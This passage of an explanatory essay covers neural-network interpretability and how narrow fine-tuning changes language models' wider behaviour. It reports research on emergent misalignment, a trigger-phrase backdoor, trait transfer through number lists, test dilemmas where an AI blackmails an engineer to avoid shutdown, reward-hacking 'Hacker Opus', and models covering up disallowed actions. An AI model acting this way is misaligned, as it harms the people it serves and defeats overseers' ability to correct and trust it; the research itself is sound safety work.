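Many researchers therefore look for features, which are properties that a network represents as directions in the space of its neurons' activity. A direction is a fixed pattern of activity across neurons, such as high activity in one, a little in another and less than usual in a third. One feature might be present when the text is in French, and another when a bracket is still open. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and chose to define it as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

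### Storing five features in two dimensions

A neural network can learn to store more features than it has neurons, an arrangement known as superposition. Elhage and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this clearly.

Suppose a network has two neurons and must store five features. It represents each feature as an arrow of length 1 in a plane whose axes are the activities of the two neurons, with 72 degrees between neighbouring arrows. It stores several active features by adding their arrows. It reads a feature by taking the dot product of this sum with that feature's arrow, and keeps the feature only if the result exceeds 0.31. The dot product of two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them.

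| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.309 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2 |

When only feature 1 is active, its neighbours' readings fall just below the threshold and the network recovers the right answer. When features 1 and 3 are both active, each has a reading of 1 + cos 144°, or 0.19, which is below the threshold, so the network detects neither. Feature 2, which lies between them, has a reading of 0.62, so the network detects it even though it is inactive. This happens because the arrows for features 1 and 3 add up to an arrow along feature 2, identical to the one that feature 2 would produce alone at 62 per cent strength.

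Such errors are rare if features are seldom active. If each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about one input in 1,000. Half of the possible pairs are neighbours, which the network reads correctly, so it makes an error on about one input in 2,000. If each feature were active on 20 per cent of inputs, the error rate would be about 13 per cent.

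Elhage and colleagues let training determine how a tiny network arranged five features. When all five were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. The researchers warned that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

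Real networks have far more dimensions, so interference is weaker but more widespread. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.04, so one active feature hardly disturbs another. With 100 other features active, the typical disturbance grows to about 0.36. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the favourable case as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Calculating with features is also harder than storing them. For some families of tasks, a network needs more neurons per layer to compute the answers than to store them, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

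Superposition weakens the case for testing parts separately. In the example, all five features pass a test on their own, but half of the pairs fail even though none of the arrows is defective. The error rate depends on how often features occur together, so a network that works well on its training text could do worse on text that combines the same features in unusual ways.

### Attempts to measure modularity

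The simplest approach is to examine only the wiring. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Filan and colleagues studied trained networks from which they had pruned the weakest connections. They treated each network as a graph in which weights are the strengths of the links, and used an algorithm to divide it into four groups while cutting as little link strength as possible. They then shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the division. A trained network often divided more cleanly than all 320 of its shuffled versions, but the trained networks were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". A later version of the work, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), found that trained networks usually divide more cleanly than networks with random starting weights.

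A group of strongly linked neurons does not necessarily perform a distinct function. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched for groups of weights by function instead. They trained a network, froze its weights, and trained a mask to remove as many weights as possible while the network still performed one chosen task.

In one experiment, a network had to calculate *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. Removing the weights needed for *a* + *b* reduced its accuracy on that sum to 20 per cent, but it still got *c* + *d* right 94 per cent of the time. The network therefore calculated the two sums almost independently, as good modular design would suggest, but it had learned addition twice, whereas an engineer would have written one adder and used it for both sums. Anyone who corrected an error in one of the network's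 adders would have to find and correct the other as well.

Csordás and colleagues concluded that typical networks specialise their weights but do not reuse them. The networks they studied were small and learned artificial tasks, so the conclusion may not apply to large language models.

#### Neurons shared between tasks

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues at MIT (2026) looked for specialised neurons in six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They chose 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1 per cent of neurons mattered most. The overlap between these sets averaged 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same area and 3.0 per cent for two tasks in different areas.

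The researchers then replaced the activity of one task's neurons with values from a version of the problem that had a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same area and 2.5 points on tasks in different areas. Language neurons were the most specialised. Disrupting them lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point elsewhere. Neurons for physical reasoning were less specialised, with drops of 16.0 points within the area and 4.1 outside it.

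These figures fit Simon's idea of near-decomposability, in which interactions are strong within subsystems and weak, but not absent, between them. GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. The pattern therefore seems to come from how models solve the tasks, not just from the different vocabulary in each area. However, an overlap of 12.9 per cent means that two tasks in the same area mostly depend on different neurons, so each area is a loose grouping rather than a single unit.

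The number of modules can also depend on the analyst's choice. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the neurons of a smaller model into 10, 15 or 20 modules, as the researchers specified. With 20 modules instead of 10, one large programming module became several narrower ones.

#### Modules that do not line up with neurons

A network could have separate modules even if every neuron took part in all of them. For example, one function might use the sum of two neurons' activities and another the difference. Damaging either neuron would harm both functions, but changing the sum while keeping the difference fixed would harm only the first.

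Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such combinations. They used a standard from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. They tested small networks of a type in which earlier researchers had found no modules, trained on 11 laboratory tasks. Removing groups of neurons gave a score of zero for selective damage. Rotating the space of activity first, to separate two of the tasks, raised the score to 0.37, and also allowing some stretching raised it to 0.47. A type of network already known to have specialised neurons scored between 0.59 and 0.73.

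Saha and colleagues reported a similar separation between grammar and meaning in language models. Their evidence is weaker because they checked which sentences ended up close together, rather than removing parts of the model and measuring the damage.

#### Dividing the weights themselves

Another line of work divides the weights. In mathematical terms, each table of weights *W* becomes a sum of simple pieces:

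*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one direction, *v*, and writes in another, *u*. There can be more pieces than the table has rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the method, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it practical for somewhat larger networks.

Infinitely many sums would give the same table, so researchers need rules for choosing one. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) states four requirements. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each must be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be active on any input. Removing any combination of the inactive pieces must also leave the output unchanged. This last requirement prevents the analyst from inventing a separate piece for every input, which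 would produce a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied these rules to their four-layer model and ended up with about 10,000 working pieces. The model used an average of 205 of them for each token, and at least 158 to predict the closing angle bracket in a short mathematical expression. It originally gave the bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one of the two most influential pieces reduced this to 0.158, removing the other reduced it to 0.243, and removing both reduced it to 0.046.

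The decomposition is incomplete. Using only the pieces marked as active, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. The rule about inactive pieces also held only partly, because many pieces that looked inactive one at a time still mattered together. The researchers had a program search for the most damaging combination of supposedly inactive pieces to remove, and measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities match. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320 steps, by which point the predictions no longer resembled the originals.

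### What happens when researchers remove a part

Engineers often learn what a part does by removing it. In language models this can mislead them, because other parts seem to compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of Chinchilla 7B, a language model, another attention layer increased its effect on the output. This was puzzling because layers are not disabled in normal use. Some researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off parts at random, caused this kind of compensation, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without it.

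Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion weights statements to judge as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the verdict. Instead of just deleting this signal, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed). They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the correct verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

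*E*(λ) = *a* + *γ*λ

Suppose *a* is 1 and *γ* is −3. In normal operation the unit contributes −2, which works against the verdict. If researchers delete the signal, the unit contributes +1. It follows the same fixed rule in both cases, though someone who compared only these two might think it had detected the damage and compensated for it.

Of the 68 units, 52 were counterweights and the other 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. Units with stronger responses also tended to have weights more closely aligned with the original signal. This suggests that compensation is ordinary wiring that researchers can map in advance. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task in these models and chose units connected with words for truth and falsehood. They also tested an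 older circuit in GPT-2, where seven of ten attention heads fitted the rule.

Another difficulty is that several neurons can share a job. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing any one of them had almost no effect, but removing all six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by an average of 0.42. Tests on single neurons would have missed the group, just as Thompson's tests on single cells missed small effects that added up.

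The group is also nearly sufficient within the six layers it spans. The researchers removed about 86,000 neurons from those layers, keeping only these six and four others that are active on most text, and the preferred word's probability changed by only 0.08 on average.

Shilov and colleagues recorded which neurons mattered together across ten million passages, without choosing a behaviour to study in advance. An algorithm then found thousands of groups of neurons. Some groups complete brackets, some copy names from earlier in the text, and some add numbers. On new passages, the groups could account for the contribution of at least one layer 10.3 per cent of the time, and of at least twelve of the model's 32 layers 3.3 per cent of the time. Many of the groups are reusable, but they do not account for most of what the model does.

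### Tracing a computation from input to output

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced whole computations through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

Researchers trained a replacement for a language model's neurons. It consisted of 30 million features, each active on relatively few texts, and the researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how active features raised or lowered one another, removed weak links, and grouped similar features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement rather than the original model, they checked it by suppressing or adding features in the original.

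The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", so the direct path alone had not determined the answer.

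Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers added features for a word of their choice at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined.

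For 36 + 59, one set of features estimated that the answer was near 92, while another computed the answer's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one, which doesn't match the computation they had traced.

The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a list of academic references, where the model had to work out a publication year from a journal's volume number. Replacing this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The model used one adder for several unrelated tasks, a kind of reuse that Csordás and colleagues had looked for without success in small networks.

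Lindsey and colleagues also found features that work across languages. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and 20 of the 27 features in the shared groups were active in all three. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language. They had to make the new features about six times as strong as normal, so the result is clearer evidence of what the features can do than of what they usually do.

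The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases are selected successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's computation. The replacement model did not reproduce the original exactly, so the team added unexplained correction terms to make up the difference. They also took the attention patterns as given, although an important step in the French example worked by changing those patterns.

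Some of the manual work is now easier to automate. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group and label the features. It identified the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. This makes the graphs faster to read but does not recover anything they omit.

### Models trained with few connections

Researchers can also impose structure during training. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

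The researchers found the circuit for each task by removing as many parts of the model as they could while keeping good performance. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In one task, the model had to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected that a quotation mark was present, another indicated whether it was single or double, and an attention head copied this information to the end of the string. The circuit had 12 parts and 9 connections.

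Another circuit chose between one closing bracket and two at the end of a list. It estimated how deeply the list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers used this to predict a failure they had not seen. In a long list, the same few open brackets are spread over more tokens, so the average should fall and the model should close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Test scores could not have revealed the failure unless somebody had already thought to test long lists.

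Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They consider sparse models unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Larger sparse models gave a better balance between ability and simplicity, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

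Even small circuits were not always isolated from the rest of the network. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections in total, and the task used nine of them. The parts of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers thought this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), could explain a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models one at a time, but could not do so for ordinary models.

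The inefficiency of sparse models supports Thompson's view that restricting interactions makes a circuit easier to understand but does not make it work better. However, much of today's computing hardware and software suits dense tables of numbers, so part of the inefficiency may come from the tools rather than the restriction. Gao and colleagues expect that better training methods and software could reduce it.

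### Whether the modules are missing or unmapped

This evidence could mean that trained networks lack modules, and that researchers are finding isolated areas of order in a mostly disordered system. It could also mean that networks do have modules, in a form that nobody has fully mapped.

The best argument that trained networks contain unmapped modules is that findings have often changed when researchers described the networks in different terms. Saha and colleagues found no selective damage when they removed neurons, but found it in the same networks when they removed combinations of neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues found functions that span multiple attention heads. Failure to find modules among neurons is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

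A weakness of this argument is that someone who tries enough ways of describing a system will eventually find one that makes it look modular, and can always blame a failure on not having found the right description yet. Controls help with the first problem. Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with shuffled ones, and Han and colleagues found that a model unable to reason did not have separate groups for different kinds of reasoning. Addressing the second problem requires a prediction that could fail, such as the one Gao and colleagues made about long lists.

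The nine-tenths of passages that Shilov and colleagues could not explain might lack modules, or the method might not have detected them. It looked only at neurons, so it would miss modules made of rotated combinations of neurons. If better methods keep explaining more of the same model's behaviour, that would suggest the modules are there, while stalled progress would strengthen the case that they are absent. The studies so far measure such different things that their percentages do not form a trend. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that fundamentally resist simple description.

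The 2026 results indicate that a trained network contains modules, but the boundaries between them are not dependable. Disrupting one area of reasoning slightly harms others, and a large enough combination of apparently idle pieces can ruin the output. Simon's point about weak interactions offers limited reassurance here, because a network has many thresholds at which small influences can add up to a large effect.

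Repair is a practical way to test how accurate the maps are. An engineer with an accurate map should be able to change a model's behaviour by hand at least as well as by retraining, even when the behaviour was not chosen for being easy to change. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece of their model that responded mainly to the first character of emoticons, such as a colon, and rewrote its output by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with modest side effects, but a conventional method that trained a small set of extra weights on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer. The researchers had also picked this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to it.

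## How narrow training changes a language model's wider behaviour

Engineers usually change a language model by fine-tuning it rather than editing its weights by hand. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples of the behaviour they want. It also lets researchers study interaction without first finding the network's parts, because they can change one behaviour and measure the effect on others. This section therefore treats each behaviour, such as writing code or giving medical advice, as a "part".

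If a model were modular in this sense, a change to one behaviour would leave the rest alone. In 2015, a group of Google engineers warned that in machine-learning systems, "changing anything changes everything". They were writing about programs simpler than language models. Suppose a program estimates house prices from floor area alone, and training sets the weight for area at £3,000 per square metre. Engineers then add the number of bathrooms as a second input and retrain the program. Large houses tend to have more bathrooms, so the new weight for bathrooms accounts for some of the price that area accounted for before, and the weight for area might fall to £2,400. Adding bathrooms has therefore also changed how the program uses area. Removing an input, a shift in the data or a new training setting can have the same effect, because training chooses all the weights together to reduce one total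 error.

The rule does not specify how large the changes are, and some may be too small to notice. Researchers have found that some narrow training altered language models' behaviour on subjects far from the one trained on, while other training hardly carried over to closely related situations.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which *Nature* later published. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on this research, the model advised a bored user to try expired medication and named Hitler as its favourite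 historical figure.

Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend. Betley and colleagues called this case emergent because nothing in the training examples concerned medicine or dictators. They compared several sets of training data:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers to eight unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Insecure code | About 20% |
| Secure code | 0% |
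| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | Almost none |

The eight questions brought out the effect well, but the rate was only about 6 per cent on a wider set that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect was weaker in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and stronger in OpenAI's later GPT-4.1, where the rate reached about half.

In the most informative comparison, the model also learned to write flawed code, but the user wanted it for an innocent reason, to use in a security class. That model's other behaviour hardly changed, so the flaws alone cannot explain the effect.

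In another experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when the request included a particular trigger phrase. The resulting model gave harmful answers when the phrase was present and behaved normally otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

Narrow training can change a model's wider behaviour even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Astral Codex Ten also describes a follow-up in which some of the same researchers trained a model to give birds their nineteenth-century names. The model then behaved like a person of that century in general. For example, it said that a woman's place is in the home.

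### A few directions inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect extended beyond code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct and incorrect answers with the help of a model. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any of the subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

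They then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Since a network can store features in superposition, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activity as a combination of a few features from a large catalogue. This catalogue had 2.1 million. The search went as follows:

1. Measure each feature's average activity on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning.
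2. Keep 1,000 features whose activity rose.
3. Add each feature's direction to the activity of the original GPT-4o, and keep those that produce the most harmful answers without making more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.
4. Subtract the same directions in the misaligned models, to see whether the harmful answers stop.

Ten features remained. Adding them made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues labelled the most powerful feature a "toxic persona". It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and its average activity was enough to distinguish those models from the aligned ones.

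In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four other models, all with publicly available weights. Strengthening single features raised the rate of misaligned answers in normal models to as much as 62 per cent, and weakening them brought misaligned models back almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

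This supports the explanation that a language model learns from ordinary text to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the kinds that would give them. Wang and colleagues found further support in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own answers and the training program scores each one. Rewarding wrong answers made reasoning models broadly misaligned, and references to a "bad boy persona" appeared in some models' written reasoning. Because a score contains far less information than a written example and can hardly describe a character, the models had probably already learned to represent this one before the reinforcement learning.

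The model trained on insecure code stopped giving misaligned answers to the test questions after fine-tuning on only about 200 harmless examples. Such examples helped even when they were unrelated to alignment.

These findings weaken the claim that the interaction is unstructured, at least in this case, because code and opinions about dictators were connected largely through a few shared directions that researchers could find and adjust. But nobody had specified the connection, and a test of the model's coding would not have revealed it. The repair is also less local than it sounds, because further training can alter any of the weights it is free to adjust, and the researchers judged the repair's success on a limited set of questions.

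Most of the evidence comes from training on deliberately wrong data generated by models. When Wang and colleagues used text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if fine-tuning left the model slightly incoherent or if the model was already slightly misaligned. The experiments show that the effects of narrow training can spread to a model's wider behaviour, but they provide much less evidence about how often this happens in ordinary development.

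### A trait passed through lists of numbers

A developer who checks training data for bad advice and insecure code, to guard against emergent misalignment, can still miss data that changes a model's behaviour. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, showed this with lists of numbers. The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue the lists. They filtered out anything that was not a plain list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and about 60 per cent afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no special instructions had no such effect.

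The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of ordinary teachers.

The trait passed reliably from teacher to student only when both had started from the same weights or very similar ones. Other capable models mostly could not pick it up from the numbers, which suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message about owls. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, apparently because they had a common starting point.

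An imaginary model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at zero. The model's output for number lists is *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *a*. Training the teacher to like owls raises its *a* to 1, which also raises its output for number lists to 1. The student starts with both weights at zero and is trained only to imitate the teacher's number lists, so its *a* + *b* must reach 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts both weights equally, and each ends at 0.5. The student's liking for owls is therefore 0.5, although none of its training examples were about owls. If the student were a different model, whose liking for owls was *a* − *b*, the same training would leave that liking at zero.

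Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for one small training step. For squared error, the argument takes a few lines. Let *d* be the direction in which training moved the teacher's weights away from the shared starting point, and ε the small distance it moved them. Let *J* be the table of how much each output on the number lists changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs on those lists then differ from the student's by about ε*Jd*. One step of gradient descent to reduce the difference, with step size η, moves the student's weights by

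*s* = ηε*J*ᵀ*Jd*

To see whether this has anything in common with the teacher's movement, take the dot product of the two directions:

*d* · *s* = ηε|*Jd*|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher along *d*, whatever the training inputs are about. If the teacher took a gradient step towards liking owls, the student's step will not, to a first approximation, make the student like owls less. The proof requires the teacher and student to share a starting point, because otherwise they would have different tables *J* and the product could have either sign.

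The theorem allows the shared movement to be zero. It also covers only one tiny step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many steps on sampled numbers. It explains why a trait can pass from one model to another, but not why the figure for owls reached 60 per cent.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Some have reproduced it in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily test this explanation on the GPT models, where the effect is reliable. The theorem does not assume LoRA, so the disagreement seems to be about whether the influence is large enough to notice in other kinds of training.

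Subliminal learning resembles hidden coupling more than emergent misalignment does. Someone reading every training example would see only numbers, much as Thompson's wiring diagram showed no path to the output from some of the cells the circuit needed. Engineers can still guard against it by recording which model generated which data, since the danger is greatest when a model is trained on data from a closely related model.

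### When training spreads too little

The spread of behaviour beyond the training examples could also be useful. Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so they want good behaviour learned from a few examples to carry over to the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, some safety researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, speculated that emergent misalignment was good news for this reason.

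Anthropic's experience with its Claude models has been less encouraging. The company had tested models on fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI assistant discovers that an engineer plans to shut it down, and also that the engineer is having an affair, and so has an opportunity for blackmail. Others offer a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different kinds of data and measured how often it took the unethical option:

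| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Average misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant does not take the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations that advise users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

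The 15 per cent is surprising because about 10,000 examples showed an assistant behaving properly in situations very like the test, yet they removed less than a third of the bad behaviour. The conversations in the last row look much less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. They worked as well as 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas, provided the advice was good. The rate was 19 per cent when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

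Another drawback of direct training on similar dilemmas was that it improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after such training, almost never attempted blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training a model on dilemmas similar to those in a test can therefore hide a problem from the people who rely on the test.

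Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure also came from training that was too narrow. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training was chat, and the good behaviour it taught did not carry over well to tasks in which the model uses software tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the chat examples improved the training, even though the model didn't need the tools. The effect of the safety training also depended on the name of the AI in the fictional dilemma, and the model behaved worse when that name was not Claude.

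Other training changed behaviour in situations very different from its examples. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not written specifically about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

These methods have not solved the general problem. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies the inner workings of models and now also aims to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

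Bad behaviour learned in training can also stay mostly confined to the kind of task where it was learned. In August 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model, which the blog calls Hacker Opus, readily cheated on graded tasks. On tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it was no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. However, the researchers could get it to do the things it had refused by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

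Wang and colleagues found that a model which learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but did not become broadly misaligned.

### Whether anyone can say what will spread

Much of this fits the hypothesis that training changes a model's wider behaviour when the examples suggest what sort of character would produce them, but has narrow effects when they suggest only what to do in a certain setting. For example, secretly giving someone insecure code suggests malice, while supplying it for a class does not. An assistant that explains its ethics reveals more about its character than one that merely ignores a chance to cheat. Hacker Opus may have learned a habit specific to graded tasks.

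The hypothesis can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. Ten thousand examples of an AI declining to do harm might seem good evidence of its character, and someone who believed the hypothesis could easily have predicted that training on them would have wide effects. Experts have also been poor at predicting such results. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, with the real ones mixed in, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising.

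People can make some forecasts once they know what kind of effect to look for. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examined why a fine-tuned model answers some questions well and others badly. It found that the internal activity a question produced before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answer would be afterwards. This helps to locate the damage from a known kind of training, but it does not identify which new datasets will cause damage.

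Zhang and colleagues also tried several training schedules, hoping a model would learn the narrow task without the wider misalignment. They found no strong runs that were better aligned and did equally well on the training data. If that result holds generally, adjusting the schedule will not be enough, and engineers will have to change the data or add corrective training.

Monitoring a model during training is more promising than predicting its behaviour beforehand. In some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active before the model's answers showed any misalignment. Engineers could monitor such a feature and stop training when its activity rises, but only if someone has already linked that feature to a problem.

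The remaining option is to test models after training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can place a model in every possible environment, so developers have to rely on samples, and that how well the results carry over to unfamiliar situations is an open question. Models also recognise tests, which makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how someone will evaluate them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what one might expect. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though its absolute figures were inaccurate.

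As with flight control software, a language model's good record is incomplete evidence about how its next version will behave. An aircraft maker can list the lines of code it changed and the functions that use them. A language model developer can list the training examples it added, but Kutasov and colleagues say they do not understand their own methods well enough to fully predict the effects in new settings.

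### Smooth error curves and sudden abilities

People have been much better at predicting one property of language models, their average error on the next token. If a model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its error on that token is −ln *p*. The average over a large body of text is the loss. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, over many orders of magnitude. A common form of the relationship is

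*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *aC*⁻ᵇ

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *L*₀ is the error that no amount of computing removes, and researchers estimate *a* and *b* from small models. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the finished model's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, which probably explains much of its regularity. If thousands of small skills each appear abruptly but at different times, average performance can still improve smoothly. Similarly, in Simon's building, a room's average temperature is easier to predict than a draught in one corner.

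Individual abilities have been harder to forecast. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must write a ten-digit number, and it gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others:

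| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

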